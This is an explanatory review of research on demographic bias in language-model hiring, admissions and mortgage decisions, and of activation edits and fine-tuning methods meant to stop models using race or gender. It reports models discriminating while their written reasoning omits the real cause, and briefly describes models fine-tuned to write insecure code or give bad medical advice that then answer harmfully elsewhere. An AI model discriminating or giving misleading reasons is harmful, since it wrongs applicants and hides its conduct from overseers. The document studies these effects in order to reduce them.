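*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) later found that instructions also failed on Japanese CVs. All five recent models it tested favoured women. An instruction to disregard gender did not reduce the preference in any of them, but removing the candidate's name eliminated nearly all of it.

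Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, found that telling Gemma 2B not to discriminate more than doubled its racial bias score in hiring and lowered its acceptance rate by 20 points. When the prompt said it was "very important" that demographics not influence the decision, the model rejected everyone. This gave it a perfect bias score, so a perfect score means little without the acceptance rate.

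Reading the models' explanations would not have revealed the problem. Karvonen and Marks examined 63 CVs for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the demographic signal, and none of the written reasoning mentioned race or gender. In one pair, the model accepted "Tamika Williams" despite the CV's format, citing a long military IT career. It rejected "Todd Baker", who had the same career, and its stated reasons included an outdated format and a government background.

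Some of the 63 may have been close calls that any new name could have changed. But Black and female candidates had interview rates 10 to 11 points higher in this test, and arbitrary changes would not favour one group so consistently.

### One neutral value at every layer and token

Karvonen and Marks found race and gender directions using a separate set of short decision scenarios written by a language model. They averaged the activations for each group over all tokens and took the difference between the averages. They then divided each component of the difference by that component's standard deviation and scaled the result to length 1.

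During the hiring test, they set the components along both directions to their midpoints at every layer and every token, because attention could otherwise bring the information back from an unedited token.

The table gives the racial gap in points, averaged over the four instructions. A positive gap means the model favours Black candidates. The last column shows the change in score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

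| Model | Bare prompt | Meta text | Meta text and edit | MMLU change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

With text about General Motors and the top-10% rule, the edit reduced racial gaps of 2.5 to 5.7 points to less than 0.6. Across all the tests, average gaps after the edit were usually under 1 point and always under 2.5.

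Results for single instructions varied more. After the edit, Gemma-3 12B favoured women by 5.4 points under the instruction about hidden assumptions, up from 3.6 before. Under the longest instruction, it favoured men by 3.2 points. Each figure is based on 222 pairs of applications, so 5.4 points is a net difference of 12 decisions, and some of it may be noise. Still, these opposite gaps partly cancel in the average, and an employer would normally use only one instruction.

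The edit also changed how many candidates got interviews. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to correcting the bias, but that can't be the whole explanation in Gemma-3 12B, because both groups' acceptance rates rose, from 48% to 67% for white candidates and from 59% to 67% for Black candidates. In Mistral, the rate for Black candidates fell from 46% to 33%, while the rate for white candidates barely changed.

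On the number line, the midpoint should leave the average score unchanged, but editing a real model at dozens of layers can change it. Even if interview rates are equal, the edited model may no longer rank candidates by their qualifications as it did before. An employer would have to check that separately, for example by measuring how strongly years of experience affect the decision with and without the edit.

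In the most informative test, Karvonen and Marks removed the names from the CVs and added a line about membership in a college's alumni network. The college was either historically Black (Howard or Morehouse) or mostly white (Georgetown or Emory). Without the edit, Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured the Howard and Morehouse candidates by 7.6 points. With it, they favoured the Georgetown and Emory candidates by 1.0 and 2.1 points respectively.

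The directions came from scenarios that signalled race through names, yet the edit removed a preference triggered by colleges. This suggests that the models turn both kinds of evidence into a shared internal estimate of race, which then affects the decision. If so, an employer could block that estimate while other information about a college, such as its reputation, still affects the decision. A comparison with edits along random directions would strengthen the evidence, since any disturbance at every layer might weaken a small preference.

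### Does the edited model still know the attribute?

Karvonen and Marks say in their introduction that their approach removes a model's ability to represent demographic attributes, but in their discussion they say it neutralises the attributes' influence on decisions without necessarily erasing the concepts. Their experiments don't settle which description is right. A model could lose the ability to recognise someone's gender and still keep its MMLU score, because questions about chemistry or law rarely depend on that ability. The appendices report acceptance rates, further gender results and the full results for each prompt, but no test of whether the edited model can state an applicant's race or gender.

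Unlike LEACE, this edit doesn't guarantee that linear probes will fail, because dividing by the standard deviations tilts its direction away from the plain mean difference. Suppose the groups' averages differ by (2, 1) and the standard deviations are 2 and 1. The edit then works along (1, 1), and the averages still differ by (0.5, −0.5) afterwards.

A direct test would use CVs in which a first name is the only sign of gender, since a model can copy a printed "she" without recognising the applicant's gender. The researcher would apply the edit and ask the model for an interview decision. In separate runs with the same edit, the researcher would ask it to state the applicant's likely gender, write a summary that needs a pronoun, and judge whether a rejection letter is discriminatory. The researcher would also train new linear and nonlinear probes on the edited activations, and repeat all the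 tests with edits along random directions and at several strengths.

If the interview gap closed and the model's other answers stayed as accurate as before, the edit would have stopped the model from acting on gender without removing its knowledge of it. If the model also began to answer questions about gender incorrectly, the edit would amount to temporary erasure.

The strength matters because a partial edit can reduce the effect of gender much more than its readability. With a strength *s* between 0 and 1, the edit becomes

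*h′ = h − s(h·u − b)u*

At *s* = 0.9, Martin is at 5.2 and Maria at 4.8. The difference this component makes between their scores falls from 2 to 0.2, but a threshold at 5 still separates them. Any strength below 1 keeps all applicants in the same order on the line, so a probe that reads only this position works as well as before. The model might also still use the smaller difference in a later layer to answer a direct question about gender, unless other variation obscures it.

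*GGSS* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on vision-language models, which convert a picture into tokens and pass them to a language model. The researchers compared photographs of faces that differed only in perceived race or gender to find the directions in which the activations changed. Their edit rotates each image token away from those directions without changing its length. It acts more strongly on tokens with a large demographic component, so it tends to leave the background mostly unchanged.

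They then asked one of the models, Qwen3-VL-4B, to name the race or gender of the person pictured. The table compares its accuracy with two measures of bias. The racial measure is how much the model's answers to a question about the person's salary or education diverge between groups. The gender measure is the difference in how often the model calls men and women nurses.

| Strength of edit | Race recognised | Racial divergence | Gender recognised | Gender gap |
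|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 14.65 | 97.5% | 0.400 |
| 0.5 | 76.2% | 6.54 | 96.3% | 0.375 |
| 1.5 | 20.0% | 5.10 | 42.5% | 0.175 |

For race, the moderate edit more than halved the divergence and lowered recognition by less than 4 points. This is close to what the employer wants, although more than 40% of the divergence remained. The strongest edit lowered the divergence only a little further and reduced recognition to the level of guessing among five groups. For gender, the moderate edit left recognition intact but barely reduced the gap. The gap fell substantially only when the edit was so strong that the model could no longer recognise gender.

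The same method partly separated knowledge from use for one attribute but not for the other. Intermediate strengths might have given a better compromise for gender. The results come from one small model answering questions about photographs, so they may not carry over to CVs.

### Edits that switch on when needed

Editing activations only when something is wrong should do less damage to the rest of the model's work. In *FairSteer*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe to detect when a language model was about to give a biased answer. Their main test was BBQ, a set of questions about social stereotypes. In one example, a 28-year-old and a 58-year-old have a meeting, and the model is asked who forgot about it. The answer isn't in the text, so the model should respond that there isn't enough information.

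If the probe predicts a biased answer, the program adds a vector to the last token's activation at one middle layer. The vector comes from 110 pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they end with the stereotypical answer or the neutral one. This edit raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy on BBQ from 71.0% to 90.2%. When Li and colleagues added the vector every time, which also disturbs answers that were already right, accuracy fell to 62.2%.

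The BBQ results probably overstate how well the probe would do on other tests, because the probe's training data included most of the BBQ test questions. On a different set of stereotype questions, the same model's accuracy still rose from 20.8% to 58.0%. On a third test, which measures whether a model assigns higher probability to stereotypical sentences than to others, the score changed by only about 1 point.

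This design is hard to apply to hiring. A wrong answer on BBQ is recognisable by itself, but recognising a biased rejection of Maria requires comparing it with the decision on an otherwise identical Martin. A probe for "biased decisions" would need labels from such pairs.

Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, make a related criticism of *FairSteer*, whose probe finds directions associated with bias labels without establishing that a sensitive attribute influences the prediction along them. Their procedure creates a second version of each record with the attribute changed, using a language model to adjust any other features that the change would plausibly affect. It then swaps activations between the two versions to find the layers where the attribute affects the prediction, and steers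 at those layers. They report better counterfactual fairness on real tabular data, though the significance of this result depends on how well the language model identifies what the attribute affects.

### Edits trained on the decisions themselves

Another approach is to search for the edit that makes the decisions fair, instead of computing a direction and hoping that it works. Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026), in *DSO*, learned an edit of the form

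*h′ = h + λ(a ⊙ h + b)*

Here *a* and *b* are learned vectors, ⊙ multiplies two vectors number by number, and *λ* sets the strength of the edit. In training, a vision-language model was shown a man and a woman with the same occupation and asked a question such as "Who is the doctor?" Training penalized answers that matched the model's prevailing tendency for that occupation and rewarded answers that went against it. Other terms in the training objective kept the edit sparse and limited how far the model's output could drift from the original.

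Bias here is the imbalance between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical choices within each occupation, averaged over occupations. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL model, a low-strength edit reduced bias from 25.8% to 15.4%, while accuracy on questions with a clear answer fell from 96.5% to 95.7%. A full-strength edit reduced bias to 8.7%, but accuracy fell to 80.0%.

Simple vector addition did worse. In Gemma-3 12B, it reduced the overall lean towards stereotypes from 18.3% to 8.2% but raised the average imbalance within occupations from 26.5% to 30.9%, probably because the vector pushed all occupations away from the stereotype, including those where the model already leaned the other way.

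The learned edit also worked on language models. When Qwen2.5 3B had to decide which of two people a pronoun referred to, the edit at full strength reduced the imbalance from 60.4% to 5.9%. But it also made the model reply that it didn't know on 45.6% of questions with a clear answer, up from 13.6%, a rate that would make a screening model of little use.

Nothing in the training objective deletes gender from the activations, so the method is promising for an employer who wants the model to keep that knowledge. But Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured decisions and general abilities, so how well the edited models still recognise gender is unknown.

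### Conditions under which these edits have failed

Nguyen and Tan tested an edit that at first looked successful but failed in several ways. They invented university and job applicants and varied only the name, which suggested an Asian, Black, Latino or white person. They then looked for a subspace, a set of many directions, through which race affects the decision.

To find it, they replaced the part of one applicant's activations that lay in a candidate subspace with the corresponding part of another applicant's. They adjusted the subspace until the model decided as it would have if the applicants' names had been swapped. The search therefore selects a subspace that the model uses to decide, whereas a probe selects one from which the concept can be read. For Gemma 2B, the best subspaces had 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions, and replacing the activations in them reproduced the effect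 of changing the name in about 85% of cases.

The bias score is 0 when all four versions of an application always get the same decision, and 50 when two of the four always succeed and the other two always fail. Replacing the part of the activations in the subspace with its average over applicants lowered Gemma's score from 13.5 to 5.8 in admissions (a 57% reduction) and from 8.6 to 5.3 in hiring (38%). In Llama 3.2 3B, the same edit lowered the score by 32% in admissions but didn't work in hiring.

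**Setting the component to zero.** When Nguyen and Tan removed the subspace from Gemma's activations instead of averaging it, the model rejected every job applicant. Removing 500 random dimensions had the same effect. Karvonen and Marks tried removing a single direction for each attribute. This worked in Gemma-2 and Mistral but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, so they used the midpoint instead.

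**Changing the prompt.** A subspace learned from admissions prompts written as prose failed when the same facts appeared as a bulleted list, where averaging cut Gemma's acceptance rate from about 41% to 4%. When the prompt stated the applicant's race outright, the bias score fell from 22.3 to 4.8, but averaging the model's entire activation did almost as well. Using the admissions subspace for hiring lowered the score from 7.3 to 2.7, but removing random dimensions lowered it to 4.0, so much of the improvement may have had nothing to do with race.

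Karvonen and Marks knew of these results and deliberately took their directions from text unlike the CVs. Their edit generalized much better. They used larger models, one direction per attribute instead of 500, and edits at every layer instead of one. No experiment has tested these differences separately. A subspace that takes up a quarter of the activation probably contains a lot besides race, including features of the prompt's format.

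**Removing a different direction at every layer.** In *No Training Wheels*, Gupta, Sethi and Sethi (2025) edited a model that classifies faces by gender and is less accurate for some age groups. Removing one well-chosen direction throughout the model raised accuracy for the worst-served group from 74.3% to between 76.5% and 79.7%, but removing a separately computed direction at each layer and position lowered it to about 50%. The separate directions worked better than the single one on pictures of birds, where the background misleads the classifier, so the choice between the two methods has to be tested on each task.

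**Editing too strongly.** In the vision-language model Pixtral 12B, Sun and colleagues found that a version of their edit that didn't preserve the length of the activations raised the measured bias to about nine times its original level. With another version, 72 of 80 responses were unreadable.

*No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025), which tested both instructions and edits to several layers at once, warns that reducing one bias can worsen untargeted ones. Directions for different attributes can overlap, so moving everyone to the midpoint along the gender direction may also shift the model's estimate of age. An employer who closes the gaps for race and gender would have to remeasure the gaps for age and disability with the edit on.

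## Training a model not to use an attribute it still represents

Edits to the activations have to be repeated for every job application the model reads. Training could instead change the model's weights so that gender doesn't affect its interview decisions but stays in the activations for other tasks.

### Hiding a concept while the model learns

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller dataset for a particular task. The model may also learn incidental patterns in the dataset. If most successful applicants in an employer's records are men, a model fine-tuned on those records may learn to favour men, even if experience explains the hiring decisions equally well.

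Casademunt, Juang and colleagues (2025), in *Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation*, try to keep a model from learning to use an unwanted concept by removing the concept from its activations during fine-tuning. The method is now known as concept ablation fine-tuning. To find the concept's directions, they first use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features chosen from thousands, each with its own direction. A person then decides which features represent the unwanted concept, usually by reading the texts that activate them most strongly.

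The model trains on the new task with those features removed from its activations. One way to write the removal is

*h′ = h − Σ zⱼdⱼ*

where *dⱼ* is the direction of an unwanted feature, *zⱼ* is how active that feature is, and the sum covers only the unwanted features. After training, the researcher turns the removal off. The finished model has its complete activations back, but its weights learned the task without the concept.

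A small example shows why the model needn't start using the concept once it returns. Let *g* be +1 for a man and −1 for a woman, and let *e* be +1 for an experienced applicant and −1 for an inexperienced one. In the training data every experienced applicant is a man, every inexperienced one is a woman, and the correct score is *e*. The model computes

*score = a·g + b·e*

and training adjusts the weights *a* and *b*. Since *g* and *e* are always equal in these data, any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly. Training in small steps from zero raises both weights equally and stops at 0.5 each. An experienced man then scores 1 and an experienced woman scores 0.

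Each training step changes *a* in proportion to *g*. Removing gender sets *g* to 0, so *a* stays the same while *b* rises to 1. If *a* started at 0, it is still 0 when gender is restored. But if the model already favoured men before fine-tuning, that preference remains, as the table shows.

| Weight on gender before | Fine-tuning | Weights after (gender, experience) | Gap between a man and a woman with equal experience |
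|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Ordinary | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 0 | Gender removed | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | Ordinary | 0.65, 0.35 | 1.3 |
| 0.3 | Gender removed | 0.3, 1 | 0.6 |

The method stops a model from learning new reliance on gender but doesn't remove any it already has. This is a serious limitation in hiring, because Wang, Shen and Thaler found that general-purpose assistants favour some groups even before an employer fine-tunes them.

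The method is also unnecessary if the data can separate the two explanations. In this example, ordinary training would bring *a* to zero if the data included enough experienced women and inexperienced men. An employer can create such data by swapping names, but it is harder to swap every college and hobby that hints at gender.

Even so, this training is the most direct attempt to keep a model's knowledge of an attribute while preventing the model from using it. Erasure and affine editing change the signal that later layers receive, whereas this training leaves the signal intact when the model makes its decisions and affects only what the weights learned to do with it.

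Casademunt and colleagues tested the method on a gender task whose training data contained a misleading correlation. The method eliminated the model's reliance on that correlation, and the model performed well on data where the correlation didn't hold. In their other task, the model had to answer one multiple-choice question and ignore another. More than one policy fitted the training data, so the data didn't determine which question the model should answer.

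The method produced the intended behaviour in 10 of 16 such multiple-choice scenarios, according to the abstract in the workshop proceedings. The abstract by Casademunt and colleagues on the conference's website gives 12 of 16, so even by that count the method failed in a quarter of the scenarios. *Steering Fine Tuning with Targeted Concept Ablation*, a sister version of the paper, reports 13 successes in 17 cases, which would fit 12 scenarios plus the gender task. It also reports that removing random features did significantly worse.

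### Limiting the weights instead of the activations

In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026) object to hiding a concept during training, because the new task may legitimately need it. For example, an employer might fine-tune a model both to screen CVs and to summarise them. If the model can't detect gender during training, it can't practise choosing pronouns for the summaries.

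Their method, GRASP, leaves the activations alone and restricts how the weights may change. A weight matrix *W* reads its input along some directions and writes its output along others. For a reading direction *v* and a writing direction *u*, both of length 1, the number *uᵀWv* measures how strongly the matrix links them. GRASP holds this number roughly constant by removing the link from every training gradient *G*:

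*G′ = G − (uᵀGv) uvᵀ*

If *v* stood for gender and *u* for a push towards "yes", training could not strengthen the link from gender to "yes" in that matrix, but could still strengthen a link from gender to "she".

To find *u* and *v* without labels, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues first fine-tune the model normally. They take the strongest single link in each weight change, discard the fine-tuned model, and train again with those links blocked. They prove that this finds the unwanted factor if the factor dominates the weight change and the intended task is varied enough.

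Their tests did not involve gender. In the main test, they fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter coding model to write insecure code, which also makes such a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They wanted the model to learn to write insecure code without learning to give harmful answers. The table includes the figures for two variants of concept ablation. Before fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code 39.9% of the time.

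| Training | Harmful answers to general questions | Insecure code (the intended task) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 4.0% | 93.9% |
| Concept ablation, directions from principal components | 0.5% | 84.8% |
| Concept ablation, directions from a sparse autoencoder | 2.4% | 87.3% |
| Labelled direction blocked in the gradients, one pass over the data | 0.6% | 78.8% |
| The same, two passes | 3.3% | 93.6% |
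| GRASP, three passes | 0.0% | 92.3% |

GRASP did best, but an employer's situation is probably closer to the rows with a labelled direction, since the employer knows in advance that gender is the concept to block. In those rows, most of the unwanted trait came back in the second pass. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues think the model learned to encode it in new directions. The intended skill also rose by 15 points in that pass, so the unwanted trait may have been low after one pass partly because the model had had too little training.

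GRASP's own search may not find gender. For a set of hiring records, the strongest link in the weight change could concern the job or the layout of the CVs, and gender could have a weaker influence.

### Removing features during training or at use

Removing features during training sometimes works when removing them while the model runs does not. *Learning from Negative Examples* (2025) examined a behaviour that a model had learned from training data warning against it. Setting four associated features to zero while the model ran left the behaviour at 88%. Fine-tuning with those features set to zero reduced it to 0%, with a modest loss of coding ability. Part of that drop could come from the extra training itself, but the 88% result suggests that the model could produce the behaviour without those four features.

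Removing the unwanted direction while the model is in use can also make it worse at its task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a small model to give subtly bad medical advice, again hoping to confine the bad behaviour to that task. Removing the direction during use cut harmful answers to general questions from 2.7% to 0.3%, but the model then refused 65 of 800 questions and its score on the medical task fell from 2.28 to 1.18 out of 5. Removing the direction only during training left harmful answers at 1.3% and raised the task score to 2.85.

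Concept ablation fine-tuning hasn't worked everywhere. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, studied models fine-tuned on one narrow subject, such as false facts about baking. Traces of the subject appear in these models' activations even on unrelated text. Concept ablation had only a limited effect on the traces, even with help from Helena Casademunt, the method's lead developer. Adding unrelated text to the fine-tuning data reduced the traces more, even when the added text was a tenth of the size of that data, but it tended to make the models learn the intended facts less well. The study measured traces rather than biased decisions, so it is only indirect evidence about hiring.

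Sometimes a concept removed during training doesn't need to be restored. Mu and Chen (2026), in *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, fine-tuned models to predict from hospital discharge notes whether a patient would die within 30 days. During training they removed features for templates, separators and other formatting, which a mortality predictor doesn't need, and they kept those features removed in the finished models. These models predicted better than ordinary fine-tuned versions.

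Training is not always needed. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, removed selected features from Gemma-2 9B at inference time. Before the edit, the model assigned names to the expected gender 87.3% of the time and to the expected race 94.9% of the time. It also assigned occupations to genders and races, a task with no correct answers, where an uneven distribution indicates a stereotype. They compared features that affect the model's answer with features that only correlate with the demographic group.

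Removing the features that affect the answer reduced gender and racial stereotypes about occupations without harming the recognition of names. Some of the gains were small. For example, one such edit reduced the measure of occupational bias by 6%. When the model had to state how much education an occupation requires, removing the features that affect the answer increased the bias, and removing the correlated features worked better. Knowing a group can therefore be separated from stereotyping it in this model, but the features to remove have to be identified separately for each task.

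### What ordinary training leaves behind

Most developers train a model on examples of good answers, or reward it for giving them, and hope it will behave the same way on other prompts. Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) tested how well this training generalizes in *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and two other models on over 12,000 examples intended to reduce gender bias, then had the models continue neutral sentences such as "My friend is a nurse".

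Each occupation's score ranged from −1, if every continuation described a man, to +1, if every one described a woman. Fine-tuning moved Llama's score for electricians from −0.90 to −0.17. Inside the model, the occupations moved only slightly closer together along a gender direction, and they stayed further apart along it than along most random directions. Reading exercises for language learners also became less stereotyped, but bedtime stories remained as stereotyped as before.

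These activations contain a stereotype about an occupation, not the gender of a particular person. A model could stop associating nurses with women and still represent Maria Keller as a woman. That would be a good outcome for an employer, but the fine-tuning didn't quite achieve it.

Bouchouchi and colleagues also tested whether the original Llama used the gender direction. Removing it at every layer reduced the average spread between occupations from 0.44 to 0.08, about as low as fine-tuning did. Removing the direction comes closer to showing that the model uses it than adding a vector would, because removal takes away something present on an ordinary input. However, a continuation that mentions no gender counts as zero on their scale, so the spread could have fallen because the model stopped writing "he" or "she" at all, rather than because it stopped stereotyping.

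Training can also make a model represent an attribute less. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao et al., 2025) found that models trained to behave well represent race less in their early layers when a text is ambiguous, such as when "black" could mean a colour or a race. In Llama 3 70B, this training reduced biased answers to explicit questions from 49.6% to 8.1%, but made the model more likely to associate "black" with guilt, weapons and negative words. The paper suggests that the model's safeguards aren't triggered because it no longer represents the word as referring to race. If so, losing knowledge of an attribute can increase bias.

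Many models respond differently to direct and indirect questions. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) began with GPT-4, which looked nearly unbiased on standard tests. For example, it correctly chose "not enough info" on 98% of ambiguous questions from BBQ. They then gave eight models lists of words and asked them to write one of two group labels next to each word. In one example, GPT-4 put "white" next to all eight positive words and "black" next to all eight negative ones. Overall, the eight models showed significant bias on 19 of 21 stereotypes.

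Bai and colleagues also asked for decisions about pairs of people. After writing profiles of a married couple, Julia and Ben, GPT-4 tended to assign Ben to lead a workshop on management and Julia one on weddings. It also tended to recommend candidates with Black, Asian, Hispanic and Arabic names for clerical jobs and candidates with white names for supervisory ones. These decisions were biased on average too, though less strongly than the word associations.

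That result seems to conflict with the hiring studies in which models favoured Black candidates and women, but differences between the tests may explain it. A model that must assign two people to two jobs has no neutral option, so even a weak association can determine the answer when nothing else does. When the model accepts or rejects each CV separately, experience and skills can outweigh the association. GPT-4 also wrote the profiles used in the job test, which may have introduced some of the bias.

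The eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and Bai and colleagues measured only the models' answers. The results show that associations can affect indirect choices after training has removed them from direct ones, but not whether the models would use those associations to screen a real CV.

### Equal mortgage decisions, unequal activations

Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, studied a model's mortgage decisions and the activations behind them. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that matched in income, credit score, loan and location, and differed only in whether the applicant's name suggested a Black or a white person. They asked Gemma-3 12B, an instruction-tuned model, to approve or deny each application.

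The model approved 27.27% of the applications with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The two decisions differed in only 22 pairs, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name, so opposite biases cancelling out can explain little of the similarity between these rates. The model's confidence in its decisions was also about the same for both groups.

The model's activations did differ between Black and white names. Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the average activation for white names from the average for Black names at the last token, where the model produces its answer. The length of the resulting vector grew from almost 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then fell to about 8 in the last. They interpret this as a racial signal that the model amplifies, learns not to use and finally suppresses.

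The growth is less striking relative to the activations themselves, which also get larger from layer to layer. The difference was about 1% of their size at both layer 24 and layer 46. The fall at the end may be due to rescaling. Gemma rescales its activations after the last layer, and common software records the last activation only after this step. Rescaling would shrink every difference, not just racial ones. The activations of paired applications also became slightly less aligned in the last layer, whereas one would expect them to become more aligned if the model were erasing the distinction.

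Tripathy and Buckmann then added the difference vector to the model's activations on 32 white-name applications it had approved. At layers 18 to 24, adding the vector at high enough strength turned almost all the approvals into denials. Doing the same in later layers, where the vector is longest, had little effect. But a late layer's vector added at layer 24 changed decisions at lower strengths than layer 24's own vector did, and the one from layer 46 reversed all 32 at strength 10. They conclude from this that the late difference is a signal relevant to the decision and not accumulated noise.

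As a placebo, they computed differences between names from the same racial group. These vectors were much shorter and reversed far fewer decisions. Qwen2.5 14B also treated the two groups equally, but its asymmetry was the opposite of Gemma's. Pushes affected decisions on Black-name applications most, and in later layers. Llama 3.1 8B treated the groups equally as well, but pushing its activations did not reliably reverse decisions. At the layers where the push had an effect, the model put less than half its probability on the two permitted answers, which suggests that the push had broken the model.

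### Why the reversals don't show use

Replacing a white name with a Black one, without adding a vector, shifts the activations by the average racial difference, and this changed 22 decisions in 1,500 pairs. The vectors that Tripathy and Buckmann added were 5 to 40 times as large as that difference. The largest was about 40% as large as the activation itself. No applicant's name could shift the activations that much, so the reversals caused by the added vectors show that race-related activity can change the decision, but not that it does so on ordinary applications.

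The vectors also differed in length, and the cross-layer test multiplied them all by the same set of strengths without first equalizing their lengths. If the vector from layer 46 is four times as long as the one from layer 24, then applying it at strength 10 produces as large a change as applying the layer 24 vector at strength 40. The late signal's apparent potency could therefore be due largely to vector length.

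The placebo has the same weakness. Its vectors are shorter than the racial one, so they push the activations less when multiplied by 40 and would reverse fewer decisions whatever their direction. The placebo shows that Gemma's activations differ more between racial groups than within them, which is good evidence that race is encoded. But the placebo vectors would need to be as long as the racial one to show that the racial direction has a special effect on the decision.

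Minder and colleagues explain that a random direction in a space with thousands of dimensions may barely affect later layers, even when the vector is long. Random vectors of the right length would therefore not be a sufficient control. They instead use the difference between the model's activations at two randomly chosen tokens. For mortgages, one could also use the difference between the activations for two counties, scaled to the length of the racial difference.

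Nearly all the reversals in Gemma went from approval to denial. One explanation is that a large push makes the model deny applications regardless of what the push represents. Tripathy and Buckmann allowed only two answers, so even a badly disrupted model would still have produced a decision. Gemma also denied almost three quarters of the applications before any push, and many of those may have been too far from the cutoff for a push to turn them into approvals. But pushing Black-name applications in the opposite direction had much less effect, so probably not every large push leads to a denial. The direction seems to matter somewhat, but the experiment can't separate its racial content from whatever else it contains.

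The mortgage study is therefore a fairly good example of a model that encodes race but hardly uses it, at least with one short prompt. It is weaker evidence about prompts with realistic details, which made anti-bias instructions fail in hiring. Tripathy and Buckmann also found that later changes to the prompt or the weights easily undid the equal treatment, which is a reason to retest a model after every such change, even if it does not use race now.

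Tripathy and Buckmann searched four of Gemma's layers with sparse autoencoders and found no features that represented race, although the average activations differed by race. A lender using concept ablation fine-tuning to hide race would therefore have had no such features to remove. It would have to use the difference in average activations instead, which may also reflect other differences between the study's 15 Black names and 15 white names.

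A better test of whether the model uses race would remove the racial difference instead of increasing it. The lender could set the racial component of the model's representation of every ordinary application to its midpoint, as in affine concept editing, and count how many decisions change. It could then compare that count with the number that change when it removes equally large components unrelated to race. If the 22 mismatched pairs came to match and other decisions stayed the same, the model had been using race in those few cases. If the mismatches remained, they might come from something else about the names, or from a part of the racial signal that the edit missed.

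## How proxies carry an attribute past an intervention

A CV seldom states the applicant's race, but a screening model infers it from a name, a college, a postcode or a way of writing. An intervention aimed at race may leave these proxies in place, so the model's decisions can still depend on race through them. The extent of that dependence varies with how the model uses the proxies and whether anyone retrains it after removing the attribute.

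### Proxy capacity and proxy use

Researchers don't agree on what proxy discrimination is. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) surveyed existing definitions based on statistical dependence, causal effects or intentions, and concluded that no single one is clearly right.

*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) builds on Tschantz's work to distinguish proxy capacity from proxy use. A feature's proxy capacity is the extent to which someone could reconstruct the protected attribute from it, and its proxy use is the extent to which it influences the model's predictions. This resembles the distinction between encoding and use, except that capacity is a property of the input, so it exists before any model processes it. For example, a photograph of a face can reveal skin colour, but a program that processes the photograph need not use that information.

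A simple proxy is a single feature, while a complex proxy is a set of features that reveal the attribute only in combination. Weerts and colleagues imagine a boys' school that began admitting girls in a certain year. Neither attendance nor age alone is a good indicator of a person's sex, but anyone who attended the school and is over a certain age is a man.

The usual statistics can miss even simple proxies. In a standard dataset from the 1994 American census, Weerts and colleagues measured how well each variable predicts sex on a scale from 0 to 1. The variable for a person's relationship to the householder scored only 0.271, yet of the 19,716 people listed as "husband", all but one were men. The score is low because the other categories, such as "own child", predict sex poorly.

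Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, define proxy discrimination by an intervention on the proxy. A predictor *R* is free of it if, for any two values *p* and *p′* of the proxy *P*,

*P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′))*

Here *do* denotes the intervention. It is hard even to imagine intervening on race or gender, but we can at least imagine the same applicant with a different college on her CV.

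Ignoring the proxy doesn't always satisfy this condition. Suppose a prestigious college helps its students find internships, so that each point of prestige adds 0.3 to their experience. A score based only on experience still changes with the college. To meet the condition, the score has to be proportional to *E − 0.3C*, where the negative weight on college cancels its effect through experience.

The 0.3 must be the causal effect of college, not just the slope in the data. In the earlier linear example, college prestige (*C = A + noise*) has no effect on experience (*E = 0.5A + noise*), but both rise with the protected attribute *A*. If *A* and the two noise terms each have variance 0.25, experience will rise in the data by 0.25 with every point of prestige. An employer who subtracted 0.25*C* to "clean" the experience variable would introduce a penalty for attending a good college.

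### Two legal categories

American law distinguishes disparate treatment, in which an employer treats someone less favourably because of a protected trait, from disparate impact, in which a practice that looks neutral disproportionately harms one group. Prince and Schwarcz (2020) explain in *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* that an employer can defend a practice with a disparate impact by showing a business necessity, but may still lose if a less discriminatory practice would have served the same purpose.

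Choosing a feature because it tracks race counts as disparate treatment. The classic case is redlining, in which banks and insurers refused to serve mostly Black neighbourhoods. If a model relies on such a feature without anyone intending it, Prince and Schwarcz expect the case to fall under disparate impact instead.

European law similarly distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, but direct discrimination doesn't require intent. It also covers criteria that are "inextricably linked" to a protected attribute, as pregnancy is to sex, and employers generally can't defend these criteria as justified. British judges took a similar view of a swimming pool that gave free entry to people of pension age, which was then 60 for women and 65 for men. The rule didn't mention sex, but men aged 60 to 64 had to pay while women of the same age got in free.

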